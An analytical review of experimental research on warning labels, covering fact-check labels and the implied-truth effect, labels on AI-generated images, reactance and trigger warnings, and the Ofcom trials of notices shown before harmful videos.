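The third group in the 2019 experiment tested this prediction. With "TRUE" labels present, participants would consider sharing 26.9 per cent of the unlabelled false headlines, compared with 36.2 per cent when the only labels were "FALSE" ones. The "FALSE" labels worked about as well as they did without "TRUE" labels. The share of participants who thought unlabelled headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3 to 16.0 per cent. This is the strongest evidence that the effect comes from what people infer from a missing label, because adding "TRUE" labels changed both that inference and participants'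 willingness to share.

However, sharing of unlabelled headlines fell below its level in the control group, which the model doesn't predict. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they share. An unlabelled headline may look less attractive beside one with a "TRUE" label. The drop was larger for true headlines than for false ones. Participants would consider sharing 35.2 per cent of the unlabelled true headlines, down from 40.9 per cent in the control group.

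In the experiment, adding "TRUE" labels still did more good than harm. Averaged over labelled and unlabelled headlines, the labels reduced the share of false headlines that people would pass on from about 21 to 17 per cent, and the share of true ones from 44.5 to about 43 per cent. But three-quarters of the true headlines had a "TRUE" label. A platform that could verify only a small share of true posts would leave most of them at a disadvantage. Quartz pointed out in an article on election misinformation that fact-checking is expensive, so how well this remedy works depends on how quickly and widely platforms can apply labels.

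The remedy also relies on fact-checkers being equally likely to check true and false posts, but they have good reason to start with suspicious claims. A reader who knows this could still take a missing label as a sign that nobody had found the post suspicious, and some of the implied-truth effect would remain.

### Replications and null results

Rand told MIT News in 2020 that the team "robustly" observed the effect. Other researchers have found it harder to detect.

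*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that the researchers ran in May 2017, before they had seen Pennycook and colleagues' results. They recruited 2,994 Mechanical Turk workers. A control group saw no headlines, and everyone else rated the accuracy of six false headlines and three true ones on a four-point scale. In some groups, four of the six false headlines were tagged either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by Snopes and PolitiFact, another fact-checking organisation. The "Disputed" tag lowered belief in the tagged headlines by 0.24 points, and the "Rated false" tag lowered it by 0.34.

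Belief in the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points in the "Disputed" groups and 0.04 in the "Rated false" groups, and neither change was statistically significant. These results are weak evidence against the implied-truth effect, although people sometimes cite them as a failure to replicate it. The rise in Pennycook and colleagues' 2017 experiment was about 0.03 points on the same scale, and Clayton and colleagues say they lacked the precision to detect an effect that small. For the "Disputed" tag, their results are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.11.

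Clayton and colleagues' tags had a much larger effect on the headlines that carried them than the tags in the other experiment did. Their best estimate of the implied-truth effect is therefore only about a tenth of the warning effect, compared with a third in the other experiment. The margin of error is too wide to tell which ratio is more accurate.

A null result from 2024 has similar limits. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* includes an experiment with 1,976 Americans who each saw 16 headlines. One group saw an AI label on only half of the AI-generated headlines, and another saw a "false" label on every false headline. Neither kind of label changed how people rated the headlines without one. But the researchers hadn't planned this test in advance, and each of the five groups had only about 400 people, half rating accuracy and half rating their willingness to share,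 so an effect of 0.9 percentage points would have been very hard to detect. And in the group with "false" labels, every unlabelled headline was true, so that comparison couldn't show whether people would believe a false headline without a label.

Labels might instead make people more suspicious of everything. Clayton and colleagues tested this with a general message about misleading articles and how to spot them, similar to one Facebook had shown its users. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12. When participants also saw "Rated false" tags on particular headlines, the message no longer reduced their belief in the true ones. Perhaps people who expect some false headlines feel safer about the rest once they see which ones fact-checkers have tagged. That would be a form of implied truth, though Clayton and colleagues did not set out to test it.

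Evidence is mixed on whether labels make people more suspicious of other content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) cites earlier research in which misinformation labels lowered trust in unrelated information. In the paper's own experiment, 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income, and about half saw a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but did not make people more concerned about misinformation in general. Each person saw only one article, so the experiment didn't test how a label affects the credibility of unlabelled items around it.

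If labels make some people trust unlabelled posts more and others trust them less, an experiment will measure only the net effect, which could be close to zero even if both changes are real. None of these experiments measures the two changes separately.

### Labels on AI-generated images

Since 2023, many platforms have begun labelling content made with AI. These labels describe where an image came from, but AI-generated images and real photographs can both illustrate true or false claims. People may still treat the label as a judgment of whether the claim is true.

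Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person saw 24 posts and said whether they believed the claim in each one. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false claims. One group saw no labels. A second saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI-generated image. In a third group, one in three posts was mislabelled, with the label either missing from an AI-generated image or added to a human-made one.

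People who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated images but worse at rejecting those with human-made images. Based on the coefficients that Höltervennhoff and colleagues report, each change was about three percentage points for a typical post. People who saw labels also believed fewer of the true claims that had AI-generated images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although this difference was only just statistically significant.

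As in the original implied-truth effect, people believed unlabelled falsehoods more when other posts had labels. But their reasoning must have been different. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, fact-checkers had not reached the unlabelled false headlines. In the AI experiment, human-made images were supposed to have no label. To conclude from a missing label that a claim was true, people had to misread "AI-Generated" as meaning "false", and then assume that the platform would have labelled any other false post.

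Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that this may be what happened, but they also offer another explanation. AI labels may draw attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph. This second explanation better fits the results for true claims. Pennycook and colleagues found that unlabelled true headlines gained credibility as well as false ones, whereas the AI labels did not increase belief in true claims with human-made images. That belief had room to rise, because participants were cautious and rejected many true claims.

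The group with wrong labels is a closer parallel, because some AI-generated images there lacked a label they should have had. People in this group rejected fewer false claims with AI-generated images than people who saw every label in the right place. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that labels make people more likely to fall for misinformation with unlabelled AI images. The comparison doesn't establish this, since a post that loses its warning should become more believable even if nobody infers anything from the missing label. To isolate the implied-truth effect, the researchers would need to compare only the unlabelled AI images with the same images in the group that saw no labels.

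In practice, platforms miss many of the images and videos they aim to label. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The experts identified deepfakes, or realistic fakes that a viewer could take as authentic, and platforms had applied an AI label to only 33 per cent of them. When the researchers uploaded AI-generated files that carried standard technical markers of their origin, the platforms labelled 61 per cent. The paper also cites some recent studies reporting that AI labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label.

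Mitrevska and colleagues argue for labelling human-made content alongside AI content, a remedy for AI labels that resembles the "TRUE" labels. They recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at faces, and found that brain responses varied with the label but not clearly with whether the face was real. If viewers can't see the difference, they depend heavily on the label being present and correct. Höltervennhoff and colleagues similarly recommend certifying authentic content, citing YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice as an example.

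Labelling human-made content as well would make it clearer what a missing AI label means, but it wouldn't tell anyone whether a claim is true. It could even make people more likely to believe a false caption on a real photograph. If they already treat "AI-Generated" as a sign that a claim is false, they may treat "Made by a human" as a sign that it is true.

### How large the effect is and what it depends on

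The best evidence that labels make unlabelled content more believable is the 2017 experiment, in which belief rose by about one percentage point. The best evidence for an effect on sharing is the 2019 experiment, in which intentions to share false headlines rose by about six points. The same research team ran both experiments, using Mechanical Turk workers who judged headlines, not full articles. The null results are too imprecise to rule out an effect on belief as small as the one found in 2017, but they make a much larger effect less likely, at least for labels on news headlines.

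The size of the implied-truth effect relative to the warning effect should depend on the share of posts that have labels. According to Bayes' rule, if people see about as many labels as they expected, their average belief across all posts should stay the same, so the total fall in belief for labelled posts should equal the total rise for unlabelled ones. In the 2017 experiment, six headlines had tags and 18 did not, so each rise should have been a third as large as each fall, which is almost exactly what Pennycook and colleagues found. In a feed where one post in 100 has a label, each rise should be only about a hundredth as large as each fall.

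Clayton and colleagues' results fit this reasoning less well. Four of their nine headlines had tags, so belief in the other five should have risen by about 0.19 points in the "Disputed" groups. The actual rise was much smaller, and for false headlines the top of the margin of error was only 0.11. Participants seem to have responded to the tags they saw without fully adjusting their belief in the untagged headlines.

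Real users could also misjudge how much the platform checks. Someone who occasionally sees a label may assume that the platform checks everything, and would then find unlabelled posts far more credible than the number of labels justifies. Or they may not notice that a label is missing. Participants in these experiments had to judge every headline, which gave them more reason to think about missing labels than people usually have. Martel and Rand's average warning effect comes from similar experiments, so it has the same weakness, but a visible warning is harder to overlook than a missing one.

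A direct test would vary only the share of false posts that carry a label and measure how much people think fact-checkers have checked. Pennycook and colleagues labelled half of the false headlines in 2017 and three-quarters in 2019, but they also changed the label, the instructions and the question. The larger effect in 2019 could have come from any of these changes. Neither experiment shows how people respond when labels are rare, which is when unlabelled falsehoods are most common.

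## The case that warnings provoke defiance or curiosity

Critics who make the implied-truth argument accept that a warning works on the item it labels but argue that it causes harm elsewhere in the feed. Other critics argue that a warning can fail even on the item it labels, because people resent being told what to watch or become curious about what they might miss. If they are right, a notice before an anti-vaccine video would attract viewers to it.

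This objection combines three claims. Reactance is the viewer's desire to defy whoever issued the warning. The forbidden-fruit effect occurs when a warning makes the video more appealing, which could be due to reactance or simply curiosity. The backfire effect occurs when a warning makes viewers believe the disputed claim more strongly. A viewer can show one of these without the others, for example by clicking out of curiosity and leaving convinced that the video is nonsense.

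| Claim | Belief in the video's message | Pressing "watch" | Watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Higher only if the viewer also rejects the warning's verdict | More often, especially after an order from an authority | Unclear, since pressing "watch" already restores the freedom |
| Forbidden-fruit effect | No change before viewing | More often | Longer if the video lives up to the warning, shorter if it disappoints |
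| Backfire effect | Higher | Unclear | Longer if viewers prefer videos they agree with |

Psychologists didn't design these theories to predict watch time, so the last column is an inference. In the Ofcom trials, people who didn't skip watched for longer after a notice. This may be because less interested viewers left early, but even if it isn't, the column suggests that longer viewing can't show which claim is right.

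### Reactance theory and how researchers measure it

The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out reactance theory in 1966. In his account, people believe they are free to do certain things, and a threat to one of those freedoms puts them in an unpleasant state that drives them to restore it. The drive grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat. The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. Bushman (1998) points out in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* that a warning from an authority should therefore be especially likely to provoke defiance, because it puts more pressure on people to comply.

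The theory doesn't predict that every notice will provoke people. An active-choice alert leaves the viewer free to press "watch", so it should seem less threatening than an alert that skips the video by default. A platform that removes the video takes that freedom away completely.

Some researchers measure reactance as a personality trait, asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I feel angry when people tell me what to do". Others measure a person's response to one particular message. A common approach, proposed by James Dillard and Lijiang Shen in 2005, treats that response as a mixture of anger and counter-arguments. The Ofcom trials asked people how annoying an alert was, which captures only part of reactance, since people can find a delay annoying without feeling that anyone has threatened their freedom.

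Many experiments infer reactance from behaviour instead of measuring it. Bushman deliberately left out questions about threats to freedom because he thought they would reveal the purpose of his study. This was a reasonable precaution, but without those questions it is hard to tell defiance from curiosity or a taste for risk.

### Warning labels and violent television

The best-known evidence for the forbidden-fruit effect comes from Brad Bushman and Angela Stack, who in 1996 published three experiments on violent television. According to an overview in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012), 360 college students read one-paragraph descriptions of 12 invented films. Bushman and Stack printed the warnings in capital letters between asterisks so that people would notice them.

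Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* briefly summarises the three experiments. In the first, warning labels made people more interested in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. In the second, the labels particularly attracted people who scored high on a reactance questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether they tend to do the opposite of what others tell them. In the third, a label that only gave information, "This film contains some violence", attracted people less than a warning that added "viewer discretion is advised".

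All three results fit reactance theory. Curiosity alone would not explain why the Surgeon General's name or the advice to viewers made a difference, since neither adds information about the film. But the participants knew almost nothing else about these films, and they reported their interest without having to spend an evening watching one.

Gosselt and colleagues suspected that this combination of sparse descriptions and prominent warnings had caused the forbidden-fruit effect. Of the nine earlier experiments in their overview, five found the effect, two found it only for boys or for one rating system, and two did not find it. One of the last two used real album covers with normal-sized "Parental Advisory" stickers, and the stickers made the albums less appealing, which psychologists call the tainted-fruit effect.

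Gosselt and colleagues tested their suspicion by showing 657 Dutch schoolchildren the covers of real but little-known DVDs and games. They varied the age rating and the symbols for violence, sex and bad language, but kept both at their usual size. The children rated how attractive each product was on a ten-point scale.

| Group | No content warning | Content warning |
|---|---|---|
| All children | 6.08 | 5.94 |
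| Aged 9–11 | 6.45 | 6.12 |
| Aged 13–15 | 5.56 | 5.61 |
| High in reactance and sensation seeking | 6.17 | 6.09 |

Only the fall among the younger children was statistically significant. Age ratings made no difference, even for children younger than the rated age. The study was large enough to detect the average forbidden-fruit effect that earlier research had found in young people, so the null result is some evidence against an effect of that size. The result for rebellious children is less certain, because answers to the eight reactance questions were only loosely consistent with one another.

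A recommended video could resemble either set of experiments. On a homepage, viewers can learn a lot about a video from its title and thumbnail, and a small label beside these would be like a symbol on a DVD cover. A warning shown before an auto-played video is closer to Bushman and Stack's design, since it fills the screen and the viewer may know very little about the video.

### Wanting something and choosing it

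People may not choose something even when a warning makes it more attractive. In Bushman's 1998 study, 360 students rated how much they wanted to taste three cream cheeses and then chose one to eat. Some saw the percentage of calories from fat, some saw that percentage plus a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and the rest saw no label.

Bushman's figures don't support his conclusion that the warning made people want the full-fat cheese more. The warned group wanted it slightly more than the group that saw only the fat content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The warned group wanted it no more than people who saw no label, and if anything a little less. The fat-content label had lowered people's desire for the cheese, and adding the warning may have partly offset this.

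Both groups that saw labels chose lower-fat cheeses than the group that saw none. Bushman suggests that warnings can change behaviour considerably when an alternative that is nearly as good is easy to get. That is often true on a video platform, where the next recommendation is one press away. But most people already accept that fatty food is bad for them, while someone drawn to anti-vaccine videos may reject the reason for the warning.

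### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

The idea that corrections strengthen false beliefs comes largely from *When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students mock news stories containing a misleading claim, which some of the stories then corrected. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it had them. A correction about the effect of tax cuts on government revenue also backfired among conservatives, but one about stem cell research did not backfire among liberals. Nyhan and Reifler explained the backfire by proposing that people who read an unwelcome fact think of arguments against it and end up more convinced of what they already believed.

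The samples were small, and in Nyhan and Reifler's second experiment the correction about Iraq no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect among more than 10,000 participants. As Zhang notes, they tested 52 issues and found that people moved towards the facts even when these contradicted their beliefs.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In 2020, Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer argued that backfire effects rarely replicate and that unreliable questions may have produced some of them. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that such effects are very rare, and that false beliefs last mainly because the benefit of a correction fades and politicians and media repeat the claims. Zhang also cites a 2018 meta-analysis in which corrections worked best against health misinformation and worst against political misinformation,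 a mildly encouraging result for warnings about vaccines.

Most of this research tested corrections, which give reasons. Experiments on short labels don't suggest that labels do worse, though in principle they could. Clayton and colleagues, including Nyhan, found that tags lowered belief in false headlines. In Pennycook and colleagues' 2017 experiment, belief fell most for headlines that suited people's politics, where a backfire should have been most likely. Zhang describes a study in which fact-checking labels on Twitter reduced belief in false claims about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, though they didn't make people more willing to vaccinate.

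### Reactance to misinformation labels

Zhang's own experiment is one of the few to measure reactance to misinformation labels by asking people directly. In March 2022, 229 Mechanical Turk workers saw a tweet falsely claiming that immigrants had stolen 20 per cent of American jobs. A third saw a label that called the claim false, a third saw one that only invited them to learn about immigration policy, and the rest saw no label. People in the two labelled groups then rated statements such as "Twitter is using warning labels to force its opinions on me".

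On average, they agreed slightly, scoring 4.9 out of 7. Those who felt more reactance, or resentment of the labels, also found the false tweet more credible and were more willing to share it. Each extra point of reactance was associated with a 0.43-point increase in credibility on a seven-point scale. Zhang concludes that reactance makes misinformation more credible.

The causation could easily run the other way, because people who already believed that immigrants take jobs had reason to trust the tweet and resent the label. Participants who expressed more hostile views of immigrants before seeing the tweet later reported much more reactance (a correlation of 0.60). Zhang's analysis of reactance adjusted for age, sex, race, education and income but not for these earlier views.

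The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. On average, neither label changed the tweet's credibility, but the effect depended on a person's views of immigrants. Zhang's coefficients imply roughly these changes in credibility, in points on the seven-point scale, compared with no label:

| Views of immigrants | "False" label | "Learn about" label |
|---|---|---|
| Less hostile than average (by one standard deviation) | −0.41 | −0.37 |
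| Average | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| More hostile than average (by one standard deviation) | +0.14 | +0.37 |

The bottom row suggests a backfire effect among the people most inclined to believe the tweet, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only about 76 people, the dependence of the "false" label's effect on prior views was only just significant, and Zhang doesn't report a separate test of whether credibility rose among hostile participants. The larger increase also came from the label that didn't dispute the claim, which is hard to explain as defiance of a verdict.

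Zhang also cites an earlier study by Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen, in which people with strong false beliefs felt more reactance to a flag from other users than to one saying the post came from a humour site. Together, the two studies make it plausible that committed believers resent misinformation labels. Neither shows that the resentment makes them believe or watch more. A direct test would measure people's views and trait reactance, then assign the warning at random and record who presses "watch".

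### Screens over sensitive images

Instagram covers some distressing images with a blur and a warning, and the user can tap to reveal them. These screens are much more like a warning before a video than a label beside a headline is. *A nervous wait* (2023) reports an experiment in which 263 American adults browsed a mock Instagram feed for five minutes at their own pace. About a third of the images were unpleasant, and each of these was covered by a screen.

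On average, participants uncovered 71 per cent of the screened images they reached. Just over half uncovered every one, and about 5 per cent uncovered none. It made no difference whether the screen warned of "graphic or violent content" or of "sensitive content which some people may find offensive or disturbing".

These figures probably overstate how often people would look in everyday life. Participants were told to expect questions about the images afterwards, which gave them a reason to look. The researchers excluded 34 people who said they uncovered images because they thought the task required it, but others may have felt the same pressure without reporting it.

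High rates of uncovering are also weak evidence for a forbidden-fruit effect. An ordinary feed would have shown participants all of these images, but with the screens in place they left 29 per cent covered. To show that a warning attracts people, an experiment has to compare it with a cover that takes the same tap to remove but carries no warning. For a video, the right comparison depends on how the viewer came to it. If auto-play would have started the video anyway, any skipping is a gain, but on a homepage, where people ignore most recommendations, a warning could increase views.

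The screens may not give extra protection to the people who are most easily upset. In two studies, *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) found that people with symptoms such as depression uncovered images about as often as everyone else. In three experiments, *A nervous wait* found that participants became more anxious when they saw the screens, whether or not they saw the images underneath, and that the warning didn't make the images less upsetting.

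Warnings often cover images that people would want to see anyway, which might be why people uncover them. In *Choosing the negative*, a study of morbid curiosity, participants preferred images showing people in scenes of death, violence or harm to neutral ones. They chose close-ups of physical harm about as often as neutral images, and unpleasant images of nature less often.

### Trigger warnings

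Trigger warnings tell people that content may upset them or bring back memories of a trauma. Research on them does include the missing comparison with people who saw no warning. Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined 12 studies in a 2023 meta-analysis, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* sets out its four results:

- In five studies of avoidance, people viewed the content at about the same rate with or without a warning.
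- In nine studies, the warning didn't change how distressed people felt after viewing.
- In five studies, people who read a warning felt more anxious before viewing.
- In three studies, the warning didn't affect how well people understood the material.

*Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful* (2019) had earlier reached the same view of distress and avoidance, including among people with a history of trauma.

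The unchanged viewing rate is evidence that warnings don't deter people, but it is equally evidence against a general forbidden-fruit effect, in which warnings would lead people to view the content more often. Bridgland and colleagues suggest that forbidden fruit may explain why people don't avoid the content. If so, the warnings must have attracted some people and put off about as many others, which an average viewing rate can't show.

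The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) reports that in one study in the meta-analysis, people who had to pick between articles with and without warnings were more likely to pick those with them, suggesting that the warnings attracted them. That choice resembles the one viewers face on a page of recommendations where only some videos carry a label. In the other designs, most people viewed the content anyway, so a warning could not have raised the viewing rate much.

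The evidence also has limits when applied to video platforms. The National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings*, a review of the meta-analysis, notes that the participants were mostly Western adults and that Bridgland and colleagues excluded general advisories such as film age ratings. More importantly, a "misinformation" label gives people a reason to think the content is false or a waste of time, which a trigger warning does not, so it might deter people who would ignore a warning about distress.

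A newer study looked at trigger warnings outside the laboratory. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes how 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a week-long diary of the warnings they saw online and how they responded. The university says nearly 90 per cent of those who saw a warning chose to view the content.

The "nearly 90 per cent" figure seems to include everyone who looked at least once, even if they usually avoided the content. Dolan (2025) reports in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* that nearly half of the participants saw at least one warning. Of these, about 11 per cent always avoided the content and more than a third always looked. The study didn't compare posts with warnings to similar posts without them, so it can't support the university's suggestion that warnings lead people to content they would otherwise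 have ignored. It is better evidence about motives, since more than half of those who looked said they were curious.

People are poor at predicting how they will respond to a warning. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48 per cent of students expected a warning to make them avoid the material, and 71 per cent expected it to make others do so. Only 22 per cent thought it would attract them to the material. A survey that asked viewers whether they would skip a video after a warning could similarly overestimate how many would skip it.

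### Who responds to warnings this way, and to which wording

If people look out of curiosity, describing the content should make them look less. Erin Simister tested this with Instagram-style warning screens for her doctoral thesis. People's strongest stated reason for uncovering an image was wanting to know what it was. They uncovered images least often when the screen described the content and most often when it gave only the usual vague warning (Simister, 2024, *Beyond the blur*).

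This result favours curiosity over defiance as the explanation. A screen with a description restricts people as much as a vague one, so reactance doesn't obviously explain why they uncovered fewer images when there was a description. Most people still uncovered the image, so a description reduces curiosity without removing it. In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), brief descriptions didn't make people more anxious than vague screens, but detailed ones did. PsyPost's *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* covers a separate experiment by Hannah Willems and colleagues, who also concluded that brief, unspecific warnings may be counterproductive.

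The forbidden-fruit effect has the best support of the three claims, but only in a narrow form. Vague or forceful warnings can make content more appealing when people know little else about it. Young men seem the most susceptible. A 2003 meta-analysis of media ratings, summarised by Gosselt and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations for males and almost zero for females, and the attraction peaked at about age 22. The effect for males is small, and it is based mainly on what people said they wanted to watch.

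Reactance probably adds to this effect among people who dislike being told what to do, particularly when an official body gives the advice. The evidence doesn't support a general backfire effect on belief. There could still be a small one among committed believers, but Zhang's experiment is too small to establish it.

These findings favour notices that say specifically what is wrong with a video and don't advise viewers whether to watch. "This video may contain sensitive material" leaves viewers wondering what the material is, and a health authority's instruction not to watch makes some of them want to defy it. Describing a false claim could still arouse more curiosity than describing a graphic image. Someone who reads that a picture shows a dead animal knows most of what the picture contains, but someone who reads that a video alleges hidden vaccine deaths may want to hear the details. The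 experiments with content descriptions used unpleasant images, so they don't show whether describing a false claim would more often satisfy curiosity or arouse it.

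## Do viewers skip a video when a warning comes first?

Few experiments on curiosity and reactance let people choose whether to watch or skip a real video, but the two trials that Kantar Public ran for Ofcom did. The 2022 trial compared wordings of the warning, while the 2023 trial kept one wording and compared what happened if participants ignored it.

In 2022, every wording of the warning made people skip more often. In 2023, the generic notice hardly changed how many people skipped overall, unless the platform skipped the video by default. The notice did make people skip earlier, and about a quarter of them skipped before seeing any of the harmful video.

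### What the notice said

Three of the six clips in the 2022 trial were potentially harmful: the vaccine clip, a fight on the London Underground after a man racially harassed a woman, and a clip with homophobic language. One group saw the generic notice before each of these clips, another saw the social-proof notice, and a third saw a specific notice that named the problem, such as misinformation or violence. The control group saw no notices.

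Ratajczak and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of skipping are the chance that someone skips divided by the chance that they don't. Without a notice, the odds were 0.73, or 73 skips for every 100 clips that people watched to the end. The generic notice multiplied these odds by 1.87. To turn that into a probability, one first has to multiply it by the baseline odds:

P(skip) = (0.73 × odds ratio) / (1 + 0.73 × odds ratio).

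For the generic notice this gives 1.37 / 2.37, or 58 per cent. Ratajczak and colleagues report 65 per cent, because they left out the 0.73 and calculated 1.87 / 2.87. Their method would be correct only if people who saw no notice skipped exactly half the clips. The same mistake affects their figures for the other two notices.

| Notice | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Published chance of skipping | Corrected chance | Estimated share of all clips skipped |
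|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| Generic | 1.87 (1.41–2.48) | 65% | 58% | 55% |
| Social proof | 2.54 (1.92–3.36) | 72% | 65% | 60% |
| Specific | 2.57 (1.94–3.40) | 72% | 65% | 60% |

The corrected figures are for a typical participant watching a typical clip, which differs slightly from the share of all clips that people skipped. Some people skip nearly everything and others almost nothing, so the overall share is closer to 50% than the typical figure. The last column estimates the overall share, using the 2022 trial's estimates of how much people and clips varied. On that basis, the notices raised skipping by about 10 to 15 percentage points, whereas the published figures imply 23 to 30 points.

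The two more informative notices did slightly better than the generic one, but neither difference was statistically significant after Ratajczak and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The trial therefore only weakly supports the idea that a notice should say what is wrong with a video. It does count against the worry that the word "misinformation" would attract people. The clips played automatically in the control group, so a notice couldn't increase the number of people who started watching. But if the specific notice had made people much more eager to see the clips, more of them would have watched to the end and overall skipping would have fallen.

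### What happens when the viewer does nothing

The 2023 trial had 2,801 participants, none of whom had taken part in the earlier one. The harmful clips covered the same three subjects, and each lasted less than a minute. Ratajczak and colleagues had planned to use the social-proof wording, but after user testing they switched to the generic notice to avoid overloading people who also had to take in a countdown. So they tested the defaults with the wording that had performed worst in 2022.

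One group saw no notice, and another saw an active-choice alert. The other two groups saw a notice with a five-second countdown, after which the platform either skipped the video or played it. The table shows what happened each time the platform offered someone a harmful video.

| Out of 100 harmful videos offered | Skipped at the notice | Skipped during the video | Watched to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
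| No notice | – | 65 | 35 |
| Active choice | 23 | 44 | 33 |
| Auto-skip | 48 | 30 | 22 |
| Auto-play | 16 | 49 | 35 |

Total skipping was 67 per cent with the active-choice notice and 65 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet 23 per cent skipped at the notice and saw none of the video. Most of them would probably have left partway through anyway, since the share who watched to the end barely changed. The trial's main measure counts a skip at any point, so it misses the benefit of skipping before the video starts.

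The 23 per cent is a share of all the harmful videos offered, although Ofcom describes it as a share of the people who skipped. The share of skips that happened at the notice was 35 per cent with the active-choice notice, 62 per cent with the auto-skip notice and 24 per cent with the auto-play notice.

Auto-skip was the only design that clearly raised total skipping. It multiplied the odds of skipping by 3.25 compared with no notice, and led to more skipping than either of the other notices. Total skipping was 65 per cent with auto-play. With auto-play, 84 per cent of people started watching, compared with 77 per cent with active choice, although Ofcom didn't test whether that difference was significant.

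A technical fault makes the active-choice result less certain. For some participants, mostly on Apple devices, videos did not start by themselves, and people pressed skip after watching for zero seconds 341 times. When Ratajczak and colleagues removed these cases, the skip rate was 61 per cent without a notice and 66 per cent with active choice, a difference that was just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .044). The rate stayed at 78 per cent with auto-skip and fell to 64 per cent with auto-play.

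The size of these changes implies that roughly 200 of the 341 cases came from the control group. This may be because Apple devices can block a video until the user taps the screen, which many people in the other groups had just done by tapping "play". If so, the fault inflated the control group's skipping rate and hid part of the notice's effect. But some people may have skipped a working video immediately, and removing them would make the notice look more effective than it was. The true effect of the generic notice on total skipping in this trial was probably between two and five points, smaller than the estimate of about 10 points for 2022.

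Ofcom considers the 65 per cent who skipped without a notice in 2023 comparable to the earlier trial. But in the closest comparison, the 2022 control group, an estimated 45 per cent or so skipped. The technical fault can explain only a few percentage points of that gap, and the shorter clips should, if anything, have made people more likely to finish them. Because the groups without notices behaved so differently, neither trial's percentages are a safe forecast for a real platform.

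### Why auto-skip had a larger effect than auto-play

Compared with active choice, auto-skip raised skipping at the notice by 25 points, while auto-play lowered it by only 7. Ofcom's *Does autoplay distort what we watch online?* (2023) suggests that people accepted auto-skip because skipping fits the purpose of a warning. Playing a video after warning about it may have seemed odd, which made people stop and decide for themselves. As evidence, the paper notes that the timer produced about two-thirds of the skips at the auto-skip notice but only half of the plays at the auto-play notice.

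However, these two proportions have different denominators. Among everyone who saw the notice, 31 per cent of the auto-skip group and about 43 per cent of the auto-play group let the timer run out, so people were, if anything, more passive when the default was to play.

A simpler explanation is that most people choose to watch. In the active-choice group, 77 per cent pressed "play", so a passive viewer usually gets the result they would have chosen under auto-play but not under auto-skip. Suppose 37 per cent of people ignore the notice whatever the default is, and the rest choose as the active-choice group did. Then about 51 per cent would skip at the notice with auto-skip (37 + 63 × 0.23), and about 14 per cent would with auto-play (63 × 0.23). The actual figures were 48 and 16 per cent, so this explanation fits well without assuming that people found auto-play odd.

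It also makes the benefit of auto-skip harder to judge. Many of the people who missed a harmful video because of the timer would have played it if they had had to choose. They may have been nearly indifferent, in which case they lost very little by missing it. But some may not have understood what the countdown would do. Afterwards, only 39 per cent of the auto-skip group remembered that the countdown led to a skip, and 44 per cent thought it led to the video playing. In the auto-play group, 61 per cent remembered correctly.

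Five seconds was long enough for most people who wanted to respond, since the median response took about three. Even so, 37 per cent of the auto-skip group said they felt rushed, compared with 28 per cent of the auto-play group and 16 per cent of the active-choice group, which had no time limit. Ofcom accepts that a platform would have to weigh the safety gain against the restriction on choice.

### Why people who watched after a warning watched for longer

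In both trials, people who went past a notice watched for longer than people who had seen none. In 2022, average viewing time for the vaccine clip was 48 seconds without a notice, 63 after the generic notice, 62 after the social proof notice and 73 after the notice containing the word "misinformation". In 2023, the average across the three harmful clips was 24 seconds without a notice and 29 or 30 after one.

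The notices may have raised these averages by screening out people who would otherwise have left early, or by making people curious enough to keep watching.

Ratajczak and colleagues first rejected selection as the whole explanation because the 2022 result hardly changed when they adjusted for age and education. But this adjustment is a poor test, since two people of the same age and education can differ greatly in how much they want to watch an anti-vaccine video. In the 2023 report, the researchers instead suggested that people who were less comfortable with harmful content had skipped the video when they saw the notice.

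A better test is the average viewing time across everyone, counting those who skipped at the notice as zero seconds. Curiosity can raise this average, but selection cannot, because it only removes people from the audience. Ratajczak and colleagues didn't calculate the average for the 2023 trial, but it can be worked out from their other figures.

| Group in the 2023 trial | Average viewing among people who didn't skip at the notice | Average over everyone | Average over everyone, leaving out videos that may not have played |
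|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 23.7 seconds | 24 seconds | about 26 seconds |
| Active choice | 29.2 seconds | 22 seconds | about 23 seconds |
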